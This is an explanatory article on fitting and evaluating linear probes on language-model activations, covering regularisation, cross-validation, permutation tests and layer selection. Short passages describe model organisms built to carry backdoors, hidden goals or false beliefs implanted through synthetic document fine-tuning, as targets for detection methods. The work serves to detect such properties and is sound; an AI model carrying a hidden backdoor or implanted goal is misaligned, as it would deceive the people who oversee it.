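# Linear probes on the residual stream of fine-tuned language models: layer choice, regularisation and what a successful probe shows

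## How a linear probe is fitted to a fine-tuned model

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a neural network. In a language model, the activations are lists of numbers that the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict the next one. The probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true. Training the probe changes only the probe's weights and leaves the language model's weights fixed.

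*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review that became the standard critique of the technique, traces probing to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the layer-by-layer version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attaching a separate linear classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks. In one large network, ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell at nearly every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a probe can do well on a layer that has learned nothing. In a digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, the error still dropped from 8% to 2% over the first layers.

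Safety researchers now use probes on fine-tuned models, which are base models that have been trained further. They try to detect a concept that the fine-tuning introduced, such as a secret word, a backdoor, a false belief or a hidden goal.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer holds an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each token position as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. Leaving normalisation aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer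 ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token before any layer has run. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer deletes it, so a probe at layer 20 may pick up something that layer 5 added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the architecture gives no special role to individual entries, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry to represent a concept. A probe uses a weighted sum of all the entries because this can find a concept's direction even when it doesn't line up with any one entry.

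The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that although the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at one layer is not simply carried forward, because the later layers respond to the change in nonlinear ways. This doesn't affect a probe, which only reads the activations, but it matters for steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changes.

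A researcher has to choose a layer and a token position to get one vector per prompt. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt yields 1,650 vectors of 4,096 entries each, counting the embeddings. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, or average over all tokens. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried both with probes for concepts such as ambition. They used short invented passages in which the concept was present or absent. At layer 0, before any transformer layer has run, the last-token probe was close to chance, as expected, because its input represents a single word out of context. The averaged probe reached 87%, which reflects only which words appear in the passage. A fine-tuning experiment whose two classes use different vocabulary can produce a good score in the same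 way.

Shifting the probe by even one token can affect the result. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how LLaMA-2 models process simple true and false statements, using the activations at the closing punctuation mark. At the last word, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes for true and false statements were most accurate in the middle layers of every model tested, but a concept added by fine-tuning may not follow that pattern.

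### Two ways to find the weights

Suppose there are n labelled examples, each with an activation vector h_i and a label y_i that is 1 or 0. A logistic-regression probe gives each activation the score

s_i = w·h_i + b

where w is a vector of weights, one per entry, and b is a single number that shifts all the scores. The logistic function p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_i)) turns the score into a probability that the label is 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

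L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + (λ/2)||w||²

The first part is the mean logistic loss. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and the loss is then 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The second part is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of w, and λ sets its strength. The Python library scikit-learn uses a constant C instead. In the notation here λ = 1/(nC), so a large C means a weak penalty. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Without the penalty, however, there may be no minimum. If some direction separates the training examples perfectly, doubling w along that direction always lowers the loss, and with few prompts and thousands of entries in w such a direction almost always exists. The penalty stops w from growing indefinitely,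 and its strength also affects the probe's final direction.

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new activation is θ·h, with a threshold that the researcher sets separately. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose activations have only two entries, truth adds +1 or −1 to the first, and an unrelated feature, such as topic, adds +2 or −2 to both. The two true statements land at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the two false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 0), which is the direction of truth. It classifies the statements poorly, because the true ones score 6 and −2 and the false ones score 2 and −6. A logistic-regression probe with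 a very weak penalty converges to a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels the topic and separates the classes perfectly but is 45 degrees away from the direction of truth.

This is a numerical version of an argument that Marks and Tegmark make with a diagram. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they also multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations, measured around their class means. This adjusts the direction to account for the interfering feature and is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. On real activations, they found the difference-of-means probe about as accurate as logistic regression, while its directions had more influence on the model's output. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that logistic regression was slightly more accurate, though difference of means still performed reasonably well. The choice of probe depends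 on whether the goal is the best classifier or the best guess at the direction the model itself uses.

### Accuracy, AUROC and cross-validation

Accuracy on the training examples means very little, because the probe may separate them whatever the labels are. The useful measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used to fit the probe.

Accuracy depends on a threshold and on the mix of classes. If 90 of 100 prompts are harmless, a probe that labels every prompt harmless is 90% accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the toy case, the difference-of-means probe scored the true statements 6 and −2 and the false ones 2 and −6. The true statement scores higher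 in three of the four true–false pairs (6 against 2, 6 against −6, −2 against −6), so the AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold at zero, the accuracy is 50%.

The gap between accuracy and AUROC can be much wider. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector, and this adds 10 to every score of a perfect probe, making them all positive. The probe now classifies every statement as true, so its accuracy drops to 50% on a balanced set. The AUROC is still 1 because the ranking has not changed. Someone using the probe as an alarm would only have to reset the threshold to restore its accuracy.

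Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. With 100 prompts, a researcher might split the data into five parts of 20, fit the probe on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is an estimate of how well the probe performs on new prompts. The researcher can also use cross-validation to choose λ or the layer, but then the final score has to come from data that was not used to make that choice.

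How the data is split into training and test sets matters as much as how many times it is split. If 500 activations come from ten fine-tuned copies of a model, a random split puts activations from every copy in both sets, and the probe can score well by identifying which copy an activation came from. A grouped split keeps all activations from each copy in the same set.

### Fine-tuning and model organisms

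Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new text, usually a small amount with a narrow purpose. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources. This method freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction beside it, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 16, this trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model, and all later differences in the residual stream come from the adapters.

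Fine-tuning normally leaves the size of the residual stream unchanged, so a researcher can train a probe on the base model and run it unmodified on the fine-tuned one (a base-fitted probe). The researcher can also train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations (an organism-fitted probe). Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) degrades when applied to another, since training can move the direction that carries a feature. A base-fitted probe may therefore perform worse on the fine-tuned model than on the base model.

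A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known property, such as a backdoor, so that they can test methods for detecting it. They can check the results because they know which property the model has, whereas nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model has a hidden goal. One way to build a model organism is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers generate many invented documents (news items, textbook passages, forum posts) that treat a false claim as settled fact, and train the model on them until it repeats the claim.

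### Concepts that stay constant and concepts that vary by prompt

Some concepts introduced by fine-tuning have the same value for every prompt. For example, if a model is trained to hint at the secret word "moon" without ever saying it, every activation from that checkpoint has the label "moon". A probe can't learn anything from these activations alone, because zero weights and a high enough b would classify them all correctly. To get a second class, the researcher needs a second checkpoint, perhaps one trained on "ship".

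With only two checkpoints, one for each word, the label "moon or ship" is identical to the label "first checkpoint or second checkpoint". The checkpoints may also differ in random seed, length of training or document style, and any of these can leave a checkpoint signature, a pattern in the activations that identifies the checkpoint they came from. A probe that detects this signature will score as well as one that detects the word. Training several checkpoints per word and holding out whole checkpoints for the test gives the researcher some chance of distinguishing the two probes.

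A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, so one checkpoint can supply activations for both classes, with the backdoor firing on some prompts and not on others. Because the weights are the same for both classes, the probe cannot separate them by detecting differences between checkpoints. However, it may be detecting the text of the trigger rather than anything about what the model is going to do. Unlike backdoor behaviour, an implanted false belief is present throughout the checkpoint, but researchers can still compare that checkpoint's activations on true and false statements about other subjects.

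### Three claims that a good score might support

The weakest claim is that the label is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from activations it was not trained on. Accuracy on held-out data tests this directly, but the score needs a baseline. Belinkov, using an accuracy of 87.8 as an example, discusses comparing it with always guessing the most common class, with probing a network that has random weights, and with training the probe on random labels. When Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels, accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50% at every layer. This control rules out a probe that would score well whatever labels it was trained on. It does not rule out a probe that relies on vocabulary, which gave 87% at layer 0, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with vocabulary. A poor score does not show that the information is missing, since the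 probe may be too simple or the layer wrong. Decodability is enough for some purposes, and Barez and colleagues accept it for a monitor, whose job is to raise an alarm.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept itself and not a correlate of it. Testing this requires data in which the two differ. In the statements about cities that Marks and Tegmark used, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe for "true" could have been a probe for "likely". Inserting the word "not" changed the correlation to −0.63. A probe that works on both sets cannot be relying on likelihood alone. Marks and Tegmark also built a set of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, which can be used to check how well a probe trained on likelihood classifies truth. For a secret word, the corresponding test uses new checkpoints trained on the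 same word in a different way.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a further test, drawn from philosophy of cognitive science. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The last condition helps show what a backdoor probe has detected. If a harmless prompt resembles the trigger closely enough to set off the backdoor by mistake, a probe for whether the model treats the trigger as present should give a positive result, but a probe for the literal trigger text should not.

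The strongest claim is that the model uses what the probe has found. Even a high probe score cannot establish this, because the probe and the model were trained separately and later layers may not use the information. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. Testing the claim requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers can steer the activations along the probe's direction, erase that direction by replacing h with h − (h·w / ||w||²) w, which leaves the probe's weighted sum at zero for every input, or patch activations from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied single residual-stream vectors into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They used the results to choose which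 vectors to probe, those above the end of the statement.

Such experiments have produced mixed results for probes. Belinkov describes one in which using a probe to adjust a language model's activations improved its grammar on sentences designed to test it. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read very well, and the model's predictions did not necessarily suffer much. The second result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold the same information in more than one place, so it can behave as before even after losing a copy it was using.

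## One hundred prompts and 8,192 dimensions: overfitting and how to detect it

Researchers who probe a fine-tuned model may have only a hundred prompts, while each activation has thousands of entries. A probe can then fit its training data perfectly without finding a pattern that holds for new prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports an experiment with this imbalance on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The released model already showed the behaviour being studied, so the experimenter did not implant it, but the statistics would be the same for a secret word or a backdoor.

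The 100 prompts are everyday requests, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died. The paper calls them values-conflict prompts because a second version of each adds an instruction that clashes with the situation, such as to be excessively cheerful. The probing experiment used only the versions without the added instruction. Llama gave a substantive answer to 58 of them and replied to the other 42 with a clarifying question, which the paper calls a derail. Five other language models assigned these labels by vote.

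For each prompt, Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at the last token before the response, at every fourth layer of the 80-layer model, giving 100 vectors of 8,192 entries at each of 20 layers. At each layer, Jalal-Kamali trained a logistic-regression probe with an L2 penalty to predict whether the model was about to derail.

The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on derails and the accuracy on the other responses, so chance is 0.5 even though the classes are uneven. On held-out prompts, the probes scored 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. They stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866.

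Jalal-Kamali also trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was given the same prompts but had produced none of the responses. This probe reached 0.72, because the prompts that lead to derails are more ambiguous and even a small model represents that ambiguity. Only the remaining 14 points could reflect something specific to the 70B model, and Jalal-Kamali concedes that part of this gap may come from the larger model representing the prompts in more detail. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap.

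### Why a perfect fit to the training prompts is uninformative

A probe classifies its training data perfectly when a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in a plane, separates the two classes. With 100 prompts and 8,192 entries, such a hyperplane exists even if the labels are chosen by coin toss. Requiring w·h_i + b to equal 1 for every derail and −1 for every other prompt gives 100 linear equations in 8,193 unknowns, which have a solution for any labelling as long as the activations are not redundant. The same holds for any n points in d dimensions when n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three points of a plane on one line.

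Thomas Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, also covers larger numbers of points. For n points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

N(n, d) = 2 Σ (n − 1 choose i), summed from i = 0 to d

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the existing points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of these cases equals the count in one dimension fewer:

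N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1)

For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two missing labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

For 100 prompts and 8,192 entries, the formula gives 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30), which is every possible labelling. Activations with 99 entries would be enough to separate them all. With 49 entries, a hyperplane could separate exactly half of the labellings, and with 39 entries about 2%. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) described the halfway point as a capacity of two examples per adjustable weight. A probe with 8,193 weights would need 16,386 prompts before half of all labellings became impossible to fit.

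Cover also calculated how far the training examples determine the label of a new one. When there are no more examples than dimensions, some separating hyperplanes put the new point in one class and some put it in the other, so perfect separation of the training set never determines the new point's label. Probes can still generalise because of two effects that Cover's calculation leaves out. Real classes tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between them.

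Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to such data and shows that the count depends on how many dimensions the points span. If 100 activations lay exactly in a 40-dimensional subspace, a hyperplane through the origin could separate at most about 2% of the possible labellings, however many entries each vector had. But activations that merely lie close to such a subspace can still span 100 dimensions, and a probe with a weak penalty can use their small deviations from the subspace to fit the labels.

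An experiment in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) illustrates the theorem on an image-recognition network. The researchers trained logistic-regression probes without a penalty for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. All 148 probes classified every training image correctly, but their average accuracy on 200 new images per concept was 81%. Because every probe had a perfect training score, those scores can't be used to tell which concepts the probes could recognise in new images. Even held-out accuracy doesn't establish whether a probe has found the concept or something that tends to occur with it.

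### Cross-validation and the choice of penalty

Jalal-Kamali scored every probe on held-out prompts using stratified five-fold cross-validation, which gives each fold roughly the same mix of classes as the whole set. With 42 derails and 58 other responses, each fold of 20 prompts has eight or nine derails. Without stratification, a fold could have only three or four, and misclassifying one of them would change that fold's balanced accuracy by more than ten points.

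Cross-validation removes the overfitting from the score, but the score is still noisy. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compares cross-validated accuracies in brain imaging, which also has few samples and many measurements, with accuracies on large independent test sets. With about 100 samples, 90% of the errors were within roughly 10 percentage points in either direction. Binomial sampling noise alone would give about 7 points. The spread between folds is a poor guide to this error because the folds share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on that spread were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. With 100 prompts, the difference between 0.83 and 0.87 is therefore too small to rank the layers on Jalal-Kamali's plateau confidently.

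If the penalty strength λ is chosen for its cross-validated score, that score will tend to overestimate accuracy on new data. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect on random data with 40 samples, 6,000 features and no difference between the classes. They tuned a support vector machine and recorded its best cross-validated score. This score exceeded 70% accuracy in 38% of the random datasets, although the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on new data.

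Nested cross-validation, which Jalal-Kamali used, tunes λ and scores the probe on separate prompts. It holds out the first fold of 20 prompts, splits the other 80 into inner folds, and uses these to compare candidate values of λ. It then refits the probe on all 80 prompts with the best value and scores it on the 20. Repeating this for each of the five outer folds may produce five different values of λ, which is not a problem because the final score estimates how well the whole procedure works, not one particular probe. In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation gave error estimates very close to the error on independent data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to earlier work by the statistician Stone, who distinguished between choosing a model by cross-validation and assessing that choice.

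### Shuffling the labels

Even a clean held-out score needs a comparison, because a probe can score 60% on 100 prompts by luck. Jalal-Kamali used a permutation test, which keeps the 100 activations and the 42 derail labels but reassigns the labels at random, so that any link between the two is accidental. Jalal-Kamali then reran the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including the inner search for λ. Doing this 200 times at every layer gave the distribution of scores that the same pipeline produces from meaningless labels.

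The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. With 200 shuffles it cannot fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds one to each count. If the labels are meaningless, the real score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it comes first by luck once in 201 experiments. Many programs compute b/m instead, which gives an impossible p-value of zero in those cases. At a threshold of 0.05 and with 200 shuffles, b/m also raises the rate of false alarms to 11/201, or 5.5%.

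Every layer from 4 onward beat its shuffled distribution, and from layer 16 onward the real score beat all 200 shuffled runs. Layer 20, at 0.74, and the best layer, at 0.866, therefore have the same p-value of 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) also used 200 shuffles in its probing experiment, and all five of its sets of text representations reached this minimum. A p-value at the minimum shows that the score is unlikely to be luck but cannot show which of two layers has the stronger signal.

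Layer 0 does not beat its shuffled runs, despite a balanced accuracy of 0.63. If held-out predictions on these 100 prompts behaved like coin tosses, that score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above chance and easily significant. The shuffled scores evidently vary more than coin tosses would, as we would expect from Varoquaux's results.

The probe has to be refitted after every shuffle of the labels for the test to work. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows this in simulations of a method that uses residual-stream probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. One version kept the fitted probe fixed and resampled only the test items, which ignores the variation from fitting. When the data contained no real effect, this version gave false positives in up to 8.7% of runs, compared with at most 2.5% when the labels were shuffled and the probe refitted.

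Shuffling cannot rule out a signal that comes from the prompts themselves, so Jalal-Kamali also needed the comparison with the 1B model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists partly trained checkpoints as another possible comparison.

### Picking the best of 20 layers

Testing 20 layers and reporting the best one is another form of tuning. Suppose no layer has any information about the labels, and each layer's probe makes 100 independent held-out guesses. The number of correct guesses has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a single layer usually scores between 45% and 55%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 useless layers should score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%. The best of all 80 layers would score about 62%. The chance that at least one of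 the 20 layers passes a test at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes because the layers share one residual stream, so 20 layers give fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. If all the layers gave identical predictions, picking the best one would change nothing and the expected score would stay at 50%. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from about 9 points to about 5.

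Nobody knows this correlation in advance, and it differs between near and distant layers. A permutation test can take it into account without estimating it, provided that the choice of layer is part of what gets repeated:

1. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels at all 20 layers.
2. Run the full nested cross-validation at each layer.
3. Keep only the highest of the 20 scores.
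4. Repeat this 200 times, and compare the real best score with the 200 best scores from shuffled labels.

Using the same shuffled labels at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If the researcher instead compared the best real score from 20 layers with shuffled scores from a single layer, selection alone would give the real score an advantage. In the example with independent layers, a typical best score of 59% from pure noise would then look like a real effect. Braun wrote down a shuffled-label test that used the maximum over layers, but later dropped it because the statistic also subtracted a control classifier's accuracy, which depended on how many features the control had.

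The full test requires fitting 20,000 probes (20 layers × 200 shuffles × 5 outer folds), not counting the inner search for λ. Braun avoided most of this computation by using ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty. Its predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so once the matrix is known, each new shuffle takes a single multiplication, whereas logistic regression has to be refitted every time.

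Jalal-Kamali ran a separate permutation test at each layer, so the p-values do not correct for choosing the best of 20 layers. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 0.05 threshold by 20, giving 0.0025. Reaching that threshold takes at least 399 shuffles, so no layer could pass with the 200 used, however good its score. The conclusion doesn't really depend on this correction, because the peak of 0.866 is far above the 0.59 that selection alone would produce, and all 11 probed layers from 36 to 76 scored at least 0.83. Selection may have raised the reported peak by a percentage point or two, but it cannot explain the high scores across all those layers.

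In other experiments, the effect of choosing the layer on the test data ranged from negligible to large. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a difference in accuracy of only 0.001 to 0.019 between the best of 12 layers and a layer chosen on separate folds. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain-wave recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In nine of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers had picked that layer on the test data.

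A simpler solution is to test the probe on a separate evaluation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picked the layer by cross-validation on the training set, then scored the probe on other datasets that had played no part in the choice. With only 100 prompts, however, holding out enough for a reliable final test leaves few to train on.

The layer is rarely the only choice, since a researcher may also try several token positions, ways of averaging or types of probe. Varoquaux ran nearly 50 standard analysis pipelines on brain scans, after switching the labels in half of the sessions so that the true accuracy was 50%. With 12 sessions of data, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. With four sessions, one pipeline reached 71%.

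### Fitting the direction on two separate halves

Another way to detect overfitting is to fit the direction twice on different prompts. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts in half and computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 40 from each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). If they had mostly reflected noise, the similarity would have been close to 0, because random directions in 8,192 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Directions from ridge regression separated the test prompts about equally well, but their similarity across the two halves was only 0.29, so a reproducible score does not show that a probe's direction is reproducible.

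Intervening on the difference-of-means direction also changed what the model did. Jalal-Kamali added multiples of it to the residual stream while Llama answered 50 prompts from the half not used for fitting. The share of derails rose from 0% with the strongest push away from derailing to 40% with no push and 86% with the strongest push towards it. The strongest pushes were drastic, since the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer. Erasing the direction at all 80 layers, a gentler test, reduced derails from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other, while erasing a random direction left them at 19 and 23. This is better evidence that the probe had picked up something the model uses than any accuracy score would be.

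### Paraphrases count as fewer prompts

All these calculations treat the 100 prompts as independent. Researchers often reach such a number by writing a few templates and having a language model paraphrase them, and a probe that gets one paraphrase right will usually get its siblings right too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

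n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. For 100 prompts made from ten templates, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. The standard deviation of chance accuracy rises from 5 percentage points to nearly 12, and the best of 20 independent useless layers should then score about 72%.

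A large effect can remain large after correcting for related prompts. The 10,709 prompts in *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, come from only 1,452 underlying harms. When *CuRSE-Bench* averaged the results within 1,410 groups of related prompts, its main effect fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. It based its claims of significance on the groups, not the individual prompts.

Paraphrases are a bigger problem when they fall on both sides of a train-test split, because the probe can then recognise a template it has already seen. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), each comparison between two responses appeared twice in the data, once with its sign reversed. The probe's accuracy was 84.5% with a random split. Keeping both versions on the same side and correcting how the text was cut reduced it to 61.5%.

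A random split can also make a probe look worse than it is. In the data for *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), near-identical examples had opposite labels, so a probe that had fitted one example in training misclassified its twin in the test set. Accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, with a random split and 0.56 when the researchers kept twins on the same side of the split. Grouping sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. But a researcher can only find this out by running the grouped split, whether the groups are variants of a problem or activations from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

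Error bars and permutation tests must also account for the groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. If all paraphrases of a template share a label, a permutation test should likewise shuffle labels between whole templates. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts would break up the templates and make the shuffled scores vary less than they should. With five templates in each class, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, and a linear probe gets the same score when the two classes are swapped. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or 1/126, no matter how many paraphrases the researcher adds.

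## How the penalty changes the direction a probe learns

The strength of the L2 penalty, λ, has a large effect on the direction a probe learns. Two probes can score equally well on held-out prompts and still learn different directions. This matters when a researcher uses the direction to steer the model, erase a concept or argue that the model represents the concept in a certain way.

The reason lies in the condition for the minimum of the loss. Setting the derivative of L with respect to w to zero gives

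w = (1/(nλ)) Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i

The weight vector is a sum of the training activations, each weighted in proportion to the probe's error on it, y_i − p_i. An example that the probe classifies correctly with near certainty adds almost nothing. Changing the penalty strength λ changes these errors, and therefore how much each example contributes to the direction.

### The two ends of the penalty path

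A very large λ keeps w close to zero, so all examples get nearly the same score. With balanced classes, every p_i is then close to 1/2, and the error is about +1/2 for each of the n/2 positive examples and −1/2 for each of the n/2 negative ones. The sum comes to (n/4)(μ₊ − μ₋), which gives

w ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋) / (4λ)

As the penalty λ grows, the probe's weight vector w shrinks and its direction approaches the difference between the two class means. In this limit, the share π of positive examples affects only the length of w, through a factor of π(1 − π), which is 1/4 when the classes are balanced.

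If the classes are separable, as they nearly always are with few prompts and thousands of entries, the weights grow without limit as λ approaches zero. Let w = Ru, where R is the length of w and u is its direction, and let the margin m_i be the distance of example i from the hyperplane on the correct side. For large R, example i contributes about e^(−R·m_i) to the loss, so the examples with the smallest margin dominate as R grows. If one direction has a smallest margin of 1 and another 0.9, the largest loss term of the second is 2.7 times that of the first at R = 10, and 22,000 times at R = 100. The direction therefore tends to the maximum-margin separator, whose smallest margin is as large as possible and which depends only on the examples nearest the hyperplane.

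Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on separable data, gradient descent without a penalty gradually turns the weights towards the same maximum-margin direction. The result depends on the optimiser. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who fitted their image probes without a penalty, observed that Adam, which uses adaptive step sizes, produced clearly different weights.

The toy case with four statements, where topic interferes with truth, shows the whole path. Minimising the penalised loss numerically gives these directions:

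| λ | Angle between w and the direction of truth | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6° | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | 5° | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 26° | 2 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 41° | 4 of 4 |
| 0.01 | 44° | 4 of 4 |

A researcher who tuned λ for accuracy would pick a small value here and get a good classifier that points well away from truth.

Strong and weak penalties also differ in what remains after erasing the probe's direction. Erasing the difference of means makes the two class means equal. Logistic loss is convex, so a probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. When the means are equal, no linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. In the toy case, this erasure moves the true and false statements to the same two points. If the maximum-margin direction is erased instead, a probe that adds the two entries gives scores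 of 5 and −3 for the true statements and 3 and −5 for the false ones, an AUROC of 0.75. If erasing a weakly penalised probe's direction has no effect on a model's behaviour, the model may be using the information that is left.

### Standardising the activations

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting, which means subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_j. The penalty then applies to the weights of the standardised entries. To use the probe on raw activations, the researcher divides each weight by s_j again, so the limit for large λ becomes

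w_j ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋)_j / (4λ s_j²)

If the activations are standardised first, the large-λ direction, expressed in the original coordinates, is the difference of means with each entry divided by its variance. Suppose two entries have the same mean difference but standard deviations of 10 and 1. Without standardising, the large-λ direction weights them equally; with it, the first entry gets a hundredth of the weight of the second. This resembles the covariance adjustment that Marks and Tegmark used, but it ignores correlations between entries. It would not help in the toy case, where the topic interferes because it moves both entries together, and standardising leaves the large-λ direction unchanged.

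### Why C = 1 means different things in different studies

The conversion λ = 1/(nC) depends on the number of examples because scikit-learn multiplies the summed loss by C, whereas λ weights the penalty relative to the mean loss. With 1,680 training examples, C = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.0006 and C = 0.01 to about 0.06. With 100 examples, C = 1 gives a λ of 0.01, which is about 17 times as strong a penalty. A researcher who collects more data and keeps the default C therefore weakens the penalty.

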